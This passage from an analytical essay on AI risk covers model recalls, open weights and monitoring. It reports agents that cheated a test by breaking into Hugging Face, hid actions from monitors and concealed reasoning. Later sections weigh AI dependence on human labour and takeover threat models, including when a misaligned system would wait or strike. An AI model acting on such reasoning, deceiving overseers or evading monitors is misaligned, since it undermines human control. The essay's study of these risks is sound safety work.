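Amodei's proposed remedy is legislation that would mandate testing and block models above certain capability levels unless safety has kept pace. Such a law would help with competition inside one country, because a company that paused would know that its domestic rivals had to pause too, but it would do less about competition from abroad.

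The people in a company who see a problem may not be the ones who decide what to do about it. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people for its investigation. According to IBTimes UK's account of it, some insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic thought new training should stop, and some employees feared their leaders would put profit first. The sources are anonymous, and OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, so the extent of the disagreement is unclear.

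### Weights that nobody can call back

If a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it can stop every copy by turning the servers off. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. The developer can then take down the download page or withdraw the licence, but this doesn't remove the copies people already have, and retraining the original doesn't change them. OpenAI could lock away the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion because no one else had the weights.

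The Fable 5 affair shows how published weights limit a government's ability to withdraw a model. When Anthropic tested other models on the task that had caused the alarm, all of them could do it. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. The United States could take Fable 5 off the market, but it could not withdraw Kimi from everyone who had downloaded it. This hardly mattered because the capability was so minor, but it will matter more if OpenAI is right that other developers' models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

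Theft has the same effect as publication, so Anthropic spent part of its six weeks on protecting its weights. An AI system might also escape on its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the AI agents that companies use internally in *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot study covering February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI cooperated. According to a summary in PulseAugur's *METR* (2026), agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, which means running copies of themselves without permission, but a determined effort by the company would have shut it down.

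METR's conclusion is reassuring about the models of early 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a few months later were more capable than that conclusion might suggest, since about a week passed between the intrusion and the alert that exposed them. OpenAI could still stop them once it knew about them, because they were running on its machines.

A downloaded open-weight model still needs a computer to run on, and whoever owns the computer can switch it off. But shutting down every copy would require thousands of owners in many countries to decide separately, instead of one developer, and some of them would want to keep the model running.

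### Acting in time

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause whatever the system is doing, which in the worst case would be about an hour after detection. The company eventually wants to automate shutdowns in severe cases.

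A response within an hour would have been soon enough in July. The agents found usable Hugging Face login details on 10 July and had extensive access to the company's systems by 12 July. OpenAI's staff moved quickly once they had the alert, but it came a week after the agents had got in.

Speed matters in a different way when one model helps build the next. A misaligned model that does research for its developer might influence its successor's training before the developer recalls it. For this reason, Anthropic has introduced an experimental waiting period. When it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to improve later ones. This is sensible, but the wait is short compared with the nearly eight weeks that passed at OpenAI between the first signs of trouble and the alert.

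### Noticing that something is wrong

Those first signs came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, which it should not have been able to access. In early July the agents caused an outage on an internal server. The staff who repaired it did not know how significant the message board was, and their repair happened to erase it. They then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

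*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the company's technical report, is harsher than OpenAI's own summary. It points out that staff saw this communication several times and chose not to stop the work or tell their superiors. On either account, seeing the behaviour was not enough, because someone also had to understand what it meant and tell a person with the authority to stop it.

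OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning its models write down as they work, but it was not running them on these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since much of the agents' reasoning openly described what they were doing. But OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, after improving its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

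Outsiders sometimes notice an AI system's misbehavior before its developer does. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. But Hugging Face could only defend its own systems, and OpenAI, which could stop the agents, didn't yet know what they had done.

Other incidents took longer to come out. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, and the company learned of it in August. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several more, including three intrusions by Google's Gemini in May that Google made public only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It isn't clear when Google found out. If it knew much earlier, its customers and the government spent the summer unaware of intrusions they might have wanted to act on.

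Companies are now checking their AI systems more closely. OpenAI has reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised behaviour that affected them. Outside scrutiny has also increased, and Amodei wants every major developer to host evaluators who have the same access as employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls for regular outside assessments across the industry, although METR concedes that its pilot was not designed to hold companies firmly to account.

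In October METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on keeping AI systems under control, published another pilot review. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

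These cases all involve systems that did little to hide from people. The agents in the Hugging Face case left messages on a company server where staff could see them, and OpenAI still took weeks to react. A system that expected to lose its support if anyone discovered its aims would have reason to be much more careful. The recalls of 2026 can't show how well companies would do against such a system, because a company can only recall a model after finding something to worry about.

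Evidence on how well tests detect concealment is limited and mixed, and it comes only from cases that somebody caught. OpenAI's tests revealed that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that passed through the company's existing tests and then failed in new ways when employees began to use it. OpenAI paused access and turned those failures into new tests. Axios's sources also described unreleased models that hid how they had reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them.

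Recalling AI systems that misbehave may make concealment more common. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find in a mathematical model that when people judge AI systems imperfectly, heavy penalties can favour systems that merely look aligned. They cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing it down. A developer that withdraws each model it catches and trains the next one until it passes the same tests could not tell from those tests alone whether the new model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better.

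## What AI systems still need from people, and for how long

Even a misaligned system that hides its aims perfectly depends on people's work until machines can do that work instead.

Figures on automation can make AI systems look closer to doing without people than they are. Ajeya Cotra of METR used farming to explain why in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in 2026. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent if farmers gave up their machines, but they would fall by 100 percent if the farmers stopped work, because the machines would stand idle. She thinks the same is true of every major sector of the economy.

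### Power, repairs, materials and money

Electricity is the most urgent need, because chips can't run without it. The equipment that delivers it lasts a long time. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which draws on practice at the French supercomputer Jean Zay, assumes a lifetime of 25 years for the power supply and 20 for the cooling. But people build the power stations, repair the lines and wire the buildings, and the United States is short of workers with these skills. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the think tank CSIS, describes skilled labour as a limit on new data centres, alongside chips and power. The American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade. Cotra would like someone to work out how automated each step of power production is, which suggests that no good figure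 exists.

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that Google uses to diagnose faulty machines in its data centres. It cut downtime by 18.3 percent on machines with GPUs, the type of chip that most AI runs on, and by 16.1 percent on machines with Google's own TPUs. More than four-fifths of the downtime remains, and dead parts still need physical replacement. A software executive told IT Brew (2026) that AI will take over repetitive jobs such as rebooting systems and leave people the unusual ones. That would reduce the number of staff needed, but an AI system without any people would have to handle the unusual failures too.

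The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. South Korea has the most robots relative to its workforce, at 1,220 per 10,000 employees, according to the federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas IFR reports*. Even there, factories employ about eight people for every robot.

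Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output in Binder's model of an automated economy, but mines are scattered. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra in Asterisk, points out that if a material comes from a particular mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't.

An AI system also relies on its developer for money and legal standing. AI systems can place orders and draft contracts, but so far they are poor at business. Cotra remarked in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 could not run a profitable vending machine, and in August Binder compared watching Claude run a small store to watching a child with a lemonade stand. Even a system that was good at business couldn't own a company or open a bank account in its own name, so it would need a person or a firm to act for it. Unlike electricity, though, money and legal standing matter only while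 people own what the system needs, so a system that controlled the mines and factories itself could do without them.

### Why chips are the hardest part

Google and some other companies design their own AI chips but depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. TSMC in turn depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. This may give the suppliers bargaining power. It also means very few people have ever done the work, so an AI system taking it over would have few people to learn from.

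Much of what workers know isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

The time available for an AI system to learn all this depends on how long its existing chips last. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in constant use. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the popular claim that these chips last three years at most to a social media post quoting an unnamed Google architect, apparently from a paid interview.

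Estimates of the chip failure rate vary widely. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found 9 percent of chips failing each year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses about 30 percent a year, a rate it takes from Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before they failed. Goedecke notes that more than 95 percent of the GPUs in Titan's best-cooled section survived for three years. The replacements Titan received in 2017 also lasted longer than the originals, so 30 percent is probably too high for a well-run data centre.

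If chips fail at a constant rate and nobody replaces them, half will have failed after a little over two years at the rate in *GATE*, or after about seven years at Meta's rate. A system that lost its chip supply would therefore shrink over several years, as long as it still had power and cooling. It would also need spare machines to cover for the ones that fail. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of errors on a large AI cluster, projects that operators of bigger clusters would need 5 to 20 percent more machines than the work requires.

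Most of the public argument about chip lifetimes is about profit. The big cloud companies write off their AI hardware over five or six years, according to Fortune (2026), but critics say it loses its value much sooner. The Dig notes that in 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some servers to five years, citing the pace of AI progress, while Meta raised its own estimate to five and a half. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a working chip can become worthless because new chips do more computing per watt, so a data centre with limited power earns more by replacing the old ones. The price of renting an Nvidia H100 fell from more than $8 an hour to around $2.50. An AI system that had broken with its host would have no shareholders, so it could keep running old chips until they failed.

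### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

Cotra defined self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 because she thought the term "artificial general intelligence" had become too vague to argue about. A completely self-sufficient AI population consists of AI systems and enough physical infrastructure that, if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

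To meet this definition, AI systems would first have to use robots to maintain power lines and buildings so that they didn't shut down. They could make some copies of themselves by compressing themselves into smaller models that need less hardware. After that they would need more chips, so their robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers, and build data centres and power stations. To last for centuries, they would also have to replace materials that ran out and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

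Under this definition, AI systems are self-sufficient only if they already do the necessary work. If they could run every power station but people still did the job, they would not qualify, because the grid might fail before they could build the robots they needed. Cotra expects companies to close such gaps within a couple of years, since the AI industry is keen on new technology and faces little regulation. This is more plausible for chip designers than for power companies, which are regulated and use decades-old equipment.

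She regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and suggests weaker ones based on how many people a given number of AI systems needs and whether those people have to be experts. In her example, a thousand unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI system tells them what to do. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough for a takeover. Cortés relied on local allies such as Tlaxcala and didn't need the support of all Mexico. Similarly, an AI system that needed only a few thousand workers might find them in one company or one small state.

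Cotra later added three milestones, defined by what would happen to output if people left. AI reaches adequacy in a sector when machines can produce anything there without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the AI systems would do more damage than removing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner only makes a computer play worse. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and that the production of chips, power and machines will reach it later. Self-sufficiency begins roughly when production reaches adequacy, so AI systems could do without people well before they did the work better than people.

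### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20 percent.

Cotra and Lee agree that companies already make humanoid robots and that these aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is their AI, as it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and fine control, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. However clever a robot is, it isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week for repairs.

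Binder agrees with Cotra about dexterity. He points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch, and that people have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s. These examples answer the objection about dexterity well, but they don't address wear, because a farmer with a hook still has a body that repairs itself.

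Lee also draws on his reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Similarly, he says Waymo's self-driving taxis could handle 99 percent of situations long before they were reliable enough to run without a driver. These examples are stronger evidence than any laboratory demonstration because both products worked. But both had to operate on public streets, which are less controlled than a chip factory.

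Cotra has two replies to the argument about unwritten knowledge. Companies will train AI systems to do what the Taiwanese specialists do because it is profitable, and more intelligent systems will be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that it would be so profitable, since a factory without workers saves their wages but may not make chips any faster. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so the profit would come from building more factories. Lee accepts that this would be profitable, but he wonders whether new American factories lack workers or Taiwanese expertise. If they lack expertise, AI could help before the robots are ready.

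His best economic argument is that companies will have little reason to pay to automate the last few tasks in most jobs. He expects the cheapest arrangement to be a specialised robot that does 95 to 99 percent of the work and a person who does the rest. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will eventually cover the odd jobs that nobody would build a special machine for, much as language models learned many different intellectual tasks at about the same time.

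Lee expects the weaker milestone, at which AI systems could direct a society of people with earpieces, to come a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes nobody would accept such an arrangement. He thinks a thousand people would be far too few and suggests tens of millions, because many small jobs need someone in a particular place, such as up a telephone pole or in a crawl space.

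*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example, not a forecast, of how far the automation of physical work might lag behind that of cognitive work. In the example, AI automates a cognitive task after about 11.5 years and a physical task after about 92. The gap comes from assuming that the physical task needs 10 million times as much computing power per hour and that computing power grows at 20 percent a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, the physical task would take about 27 years.

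Cotra also thinks AI might not need robots, because a very intelligent system could direct laboratory work and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that intelligence alone would be enough. He argues in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* that living things are too complex to predict, so even a superhuman system would have to run slow experiments in the real world. He seems right that it would need experiments, but his argument leaves open how many.

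They mostly agree on what to watch for. Cotra would want to see better robot hands, rising production, progress in general-purpose robot control, and fewer tasks done by people at TSMC and in power production. She would push her forecast back if robot control stopped improving. Lee would watch the number, cost and repair needs of humanoid robots in particular. He would take a sharp rise in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were still poor.

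Humanoid robot shipments are now rising fast. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, puts them above 22,000 for the first half of 2026, and Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, relays an estimate of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. But shipment counts are weak evidence about cost or reliability, and many buyers don't use the robots for productive work. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies collecting training data. Carmakers, among the most important early customers, had only single- or double-digit numbers of them in their plants. This evidence should probably move Lee a little towards Cotra's view, but it doesn't yet bear on his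 point about repairs.

### Three stages of industrial automation

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how machines might take over physical production. They expect this to happen in three stages, beginning after AI has automated most intellectual work.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour and still depends completely on people for physical work. Workers carry phones or sensors, and AI systems watch what they do, advise them in real time and plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They combine a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs. The tripling looks optimistic, because the best firms may also have better machines and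 locations, which advice can't provide.

Autonomous robot factories come next. Robots gradually replace the workers until they can do every job, including making more robots. A network of factories makes the parts for the machines that make the parts, so the network as a whole reproduces even if no single robot can copy itself. At this stage, AI systems could become self-sufficient.

The last stage is nanotechnology, or very small machinery. Small things are quicker to build, and small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours and fruit flies can in days, so Davidson and Hadshar think the stock of machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Nobody has built such machines, and biology shows only that these speeds are physically possible.

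### How fast robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year for the early robot factories. They reach this figure in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

One estimate starts from how quickly factories produce the value of their own equipment. In 2022, American manufacturing produced a little under half the value of its buildings and machines, so it would take about two years to replace them all if it made nothing else. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, cutting the time to a year or less.

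Their other method is to calculate how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at the pace of a very good worker might do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But robots on this scale would need new factories, and building those in a few weeks would be extremely expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also finds that a robot could pay for itself in under six months, but it starts from the same $100,000 price, so it adds little independent support.

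Davidson and Hadshar don't hold firmly to one year, and they end their appendix by saying that early doublings would probably take "a few years". By their count, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and at the 9 percent growth of 2025 it would take about eight to double again.

Binder reaches a similar answer from more detailed data. He uses the American government's tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these he calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and everything it made was reinvested. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories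 would have no workers.

Growth would start more slowly than this because hardly any of the robots and factories needed exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production could still rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. His tables make this estimate better than a calculation about a single robot, but he assumes that AI can already do any job a person can, and he doesn't predict when AI will reach that point.

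He also argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer to the claim that needing people for a few jobs would stop growth. But such an economy would still fail without those workers, so AI systems could have an enormous industrial base and not be self-sufficient.

How long it takes to build a full robot workforce depends heavily on how fast the number of robots doubles. Suppose there are 100,000 robots that can do any physical job. That is close to the 90,000 humanoids that Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship in 2026, although today's models can do far less. If a full industrial workforce takes 100 million robots, the lower of two figures that Lee mentions, the stock has to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings.

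The pace may increase. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as companies make more of them. If costs fell as they have across the whole economy, the growth rate would double after every three doublings of the stock of robots. The table gives the total time with and without this effect.

| Initial doubling time | Time to 100 million robots at a constant pace | Time if the growth rate doubles after every three doublings |
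|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | about 5 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | about 11 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | about 27 years |
| 8 years (the 2025 rate) | 80 years | about 43 years |

If the doubling time is constant but five years instead of one, the wait grows from a decade to half a century. Starting with the 5 million industrial robots already in factories would leave only a little over four doublings, but most of those machines do one job in one place.

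Breakdowns also lengthen the doubling time. If each robot lasted a year, a workforce of 100 million would need 100 million replacements a year just to stay the same size. But Lee is less pessimistic about the build-up than his forecast suggests. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all the physical abilities of a human to 100 million or a billion of them, which implies a doubling time of two years or less. He and Cotra disagree mainly about how soon that first robot will exist.

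All these estimates assume that people help. Davidson and Hadshar count on human workers and existing factories for the early doublings, and Binder expects investors to put in a lot of money. The estimates therefore show how fast the host economy could build a base for AI systems if the people in it wanted the robots for themselves. An AI system that broke with those people when there were only 100,000 robots would have to get through the first few doublings without the workers, factories or investors, while its chips wore out.

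## The argument that dependence holds a misaligned system hostage

AI systems still need people's work, and some writers conclude that people are safe from extermination until that changes. That depends on how highly the system prioritizes its survival and how much risk it will accept. Even a system that needs people alive might try to rule them.

### Hostages and unequal dependence

In strategy and economics, a hostage is anything, not just a person, that one side values and the other can destroy. The economist Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear standoff to an exchange of hostages, because each side could destroy the other's cities. Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier that builds a factory to serve a single customer loses most of its investment if the customer leaves, so it may want the customer to put something at risk too. Williamson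 distinguishes such commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to get an advantage.

People could hold a misaligned AI system hostage by threatening to destroy or stop maintaining the chips and power supply it runs on. But the economy is coming to rely on AI as well, so each side can hurt the other. Albert Hirschman studied this kind of mutual dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Nazi Germany bought a large share of Bulgaria's exports, but trade with Bulgaria mattered little to Germany, so the possibility that trade would end gave Germany power over Bulgaria. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye generalized this in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), arguing that dependence gives power only to the side that would lose less if the relationship ended, once both sides have had time to look for substitutes.

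At the moment, people would lose less than AI systems if each had to do without the other. People got by without modern AI until a few years ago, but no AI system has ever operated without people. This advantage will shrink as people rely more on AI and machines take over more of the work.

But a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person making it more than the target, as long as the target believes it. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the examples of price wars and lawsuits. People might therefore restrain an AI system by threatening a shutdown that would ruin them too, but only if the system believed they would go through with it. An online summary of Williamson's article makes the same objection to hostages in general, that when the time comes, whoever holds the hostage will do what serves them best, whatever they said earlier.

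The simplest argument that dependence protects people avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on anyone carrying out a threat. If everyone were dead, the power stations would stop because nobody would be left to run them.

### Heninger's argument

Jeffrey Heninger made this argument for AI Impacts, in reply to a scenario from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI system kills everyone on Earth within the same second. Heninger accepts that people would lose such a conflict but denies that the AI would win.

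1. The system has long-term goals, so it wants to survive in order to pursue them.
2. The people it would kill maintain everything it runs on.
3. It can't be confident of replacing them without testing whether it can do their work.
4. People would notice the tests.
5. So a system that thinks ahead will not kill everyone.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, criticised the argument in a comment on the AI Impacts post. He agrees that a power-seeking system would need the Earth to stay habitable for people for more than zero days, and he finds it interesting to ask how many more. But he complains that Heninger never considers what an AI trying hard to solve these problems would do, and so misses obvious partial solutions and overstates the difficulties.

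Dependence would not deter a system without long-term goals, though such a system would also have less reason to attack. Heninger concedes that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI system might do something similar. *One does not simply replace the humans*, an online essay with a similar argument, treats a genocidal system that doesn't care about its own survival as the worst case, but adds that even this system might want to stay around to check that everyone was dead. That is only slightly reassuring, because the check might take months, while many of the existing chips would last for years.

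A system might also fail to think ahead. A commenter on Heninger's LessWrong forum post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 program whose creator had told it to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI and seizes enough computers and power to do terrible damage. Later it needs repairs, but nobody is left to make them. The commenter compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were trying to cheat on a test, so AI systems can already do serious damage without any plan for their own future.

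Heninger is right that today's AI systems could not keep running for long without people. But a system might accept the survival of only a small part of itself. In a later debate, Byrnes asked his opponent to imagine that everyone has died, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and every chip can run another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap and repair each other.

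Byrnes's opponent answered that the electricity grid would fail within days. Byrnes pointed out that the AI in his story doesn't use the grid, and that solar cells can last 30 years. His opponent then accepted that such an AI could rebuild its supply chains, though slowly and painfully. The AI would eventually have to make new chips, and Byrnes suggested that it could draw the circuits with electron beams, using machines much slower than ASML's but far easier to build. No human business would pay for the enormous warehouses of machines this would take, but an AI with no competitors and plenty of time might build them.

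This is a good answer if an AI of that ability can run on one chip. The most capable models now need many chips, although Byrnes expects later systems to be far more efficient. His scenario also requires robots that can repair other robots without spare parts or technicians, which robots in 2026 are far from being able to do. The scenario shows that Heninger's argument depends on how much equipment a system needs, but it doesn't show that a system could survive today.

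Heninger argues that an AI that killed everyone before it had run a chip factory would be risking its future on untested skills. Good robot hands would not be enough, since people have good hands and still find these skills hard to learn. One LessWrong commenter replied that any system able to kill everyone at once would already have made itself independent, but in saying so the commenter concedes Heninger's main point, that independence has to come first. Another commenter doubted that any human skill would be beyond recovery for an AI with good senses and hands, and suggested that automated industry might give it years to learn. This reply is stronger because it would let the AI do some of its learning after the attack.

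Heninger thinks it would be much easier to catch an AI making its own chips or running its own power grid than to catch it lying about its goals. This is probably true if the AI does these things on its own initiative. But companies expect to profit from automated chip factories and power stations, so they would do the testing themselves and announce the results to their investors. People would see this happening and have no reason to be alarmed.

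Another comment at AI Impacts contains a thought experiment about a person with as much influence as people might give AI systems within a decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company. The question is whether this person could make it easier for an AI to keep running without people. A chief financial officer could approve a stock of spare chips, a contract for robotic maintenance or a data centre with its own power plant, and each would look like an ordinary business decision.

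Under Heninger's argument, a system with long-term goals and good judgement therefore has a strong reason not to kill everyone yet. That reason disappears once machines can do the work that people do now, and people are trying to reach that point as fast as they can.

### Ruling people instead of killing them

Dependence may deter a misaligned system from exterminating people but not from taking control of them and keeping them working. Spanish colonists in Peru depended on tribute from native communities, yet many treated those communities brutally. Cold Takes counts it as a defeat for humanity if AI systems enslave or imprison everyone, so by that standard a system could win while keeping alive all the workers it needs.

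Heninger considers whether an AI might enslave the people whose skills it needs, or persuade them to help. He replies that it would need the cooperation of all of them, which seems much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing. These people live in many countries and may not share an ideology. Taking control of Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States at once would be hard. But this obstacle differs from the one his argument began with, because a system that managed to conquer these countries would no longer be destroying itself.

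*The Silicon Leash*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that force wouldn't work even then, because nobody can extract unwritten knowledge from people who refuse to cooperate. Its main evidence is the gap between the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung. Both use the same ASML machines, but by the essay's figures, more than 90 percent of TSMC's most advanced chips worked in 2025, compared with about half of Samsung's. TSMC gave American engineers for its Arizona factory 12 to 18 months of practical training in Taiwan.

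These figures are good evidence that the knowledge is hard to pass on, but weaker evidence that a ruler could not use it. Samsung can't order TSMC's engineers to work for it, but a ruler of Taiwan could, and the engineers would only have to go on doing their jobs. For example, the Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his colleagues designed a successful bomber, the Tu-2, while they were Stalin's prisoners. Forced workers may commit sabotage, as *The Silicon Leash* warns, and a system that didn't understand their work would find it hard to catch them. But the system might also pay them well, so that most wouldn't want to resist.

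A threat to strike against an AI ruler may also lack credibility. Killing everyone would automatically damage an AI's power supply, but people living under its rule would have to choose to stop work. Each worker who did so might lose an income or worse while others carried on. The strike could collapse, as Gonzalo Pizarro's army did, once each worker expected the others to give in.

Dependence doesn't even protect everyone's life. One of the LessWrong commenters expected that a greedy AI's most efficient route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people around, possibly for several generations. They could be a small fraction of the people alive now. An AI ruler would have a reason to keep the workers it needed and the people who fed and trained them, but no one else.

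### When waiting is better than striking or cooperating

A dependent system can also wait, so dependence may delay an attack without preventing it. Cold Takes expects hostile AI systems to behave themselves most of the time while their numbers and power grow. It compares them to a population that avoids isolated, hopeless attacks on its government until it has a real chance of winning.

But while the system waits, people may discover its aims and recall it, its developer may replace it with a successor that has different goals, or a rival system may take over first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's framework for power-seeking helps to weigh these risks. He asks how a takeover attempt compares, from the system's point of view, with its best alternative. That depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the system would gain, how bad failure would be and how strongly the system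 objects to the steps involved, such as lying or killing.

If *p* is the chance of success, and *S*, *F* and *A* are the values the system places on success, failure and its best alternative, then it prefers to try when

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *A*.

Any reluctance to lie or kill lowers the values of *S* and *F*. Dependence mainly lowers *p*, because an attack that stops the power supply is likely to fail.

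The table applies this to three options with invented numbers. Success is worth 100 to the system, and failure or recall is worth nothing. An attack has a 5 percent chance of success now, and an 80 percent chance once the system no longer needs people. If the system waits, it has a 50 percent chance of lasting that long, except in the bottom row, where the chance is 5 percent because its developer is about to replace it.

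| Situation | Cooperate permanently | Wait, then strike | Strike now | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system can get much of what it wants by cooperating | 60 | 40 | 5 | Cooperate |
| Cooperation offers it little | 20 | 40 | 5 | Wait |
| Its developer is about to replace it | 2 | 4 | 5 | Strike |

Dependence makes an immediate strike a poor choice in the top two rows. But it has much less effect on the choice between waiting and cooperating, which depends on what the system can get from people and how likely they are to catch it. People would also struggle to tell which it had chosen, because a waiting system behaves just like a cooperating one until it strikes.

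The bottom row shows how the threat of recall can backfire. A higher risk of discovery makes waiting less attractive, and a system that could do well by cooperating might give up its takeover plans. But if its developer will replace it however well it behaves, it has little to lose by attacking early, even with a small chance of success. Cortés was in a similar position in 1519, when he could expect the governor of Cuba to arrest him if he returned.

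Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that some systems could take over easily and in many ways. If that were so, almost any ambition would be enough to make a system try, and it could find a way around most of its scruples. A system that depends on people has fewer ways to take over and worse odds of success. Even imperfect training might then be enough to keep it from trying, for instance if it left the system with a moderate dislike of deceiving or harming people. The most useful effect of dependence may be that, while it lasts, it makes the developer's training matter more.

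Dependence also creates a dangerous moment when it is about to end. Schelling notes that a country close to acquiring an irresistible surprise weapon may have reason to renounce it, because its enemy might otherwise attack while it still can. An AI system close to self-sufficiency would face the same danger from people who understood what was happening, and would want to promise that it meant no harm. But Schelling says an enforceable promise needs someone who can punish a breach and some way to detect one. People might be unable to punish a self-sufficient system, and they can't reliably read AI systems' intentions even now.

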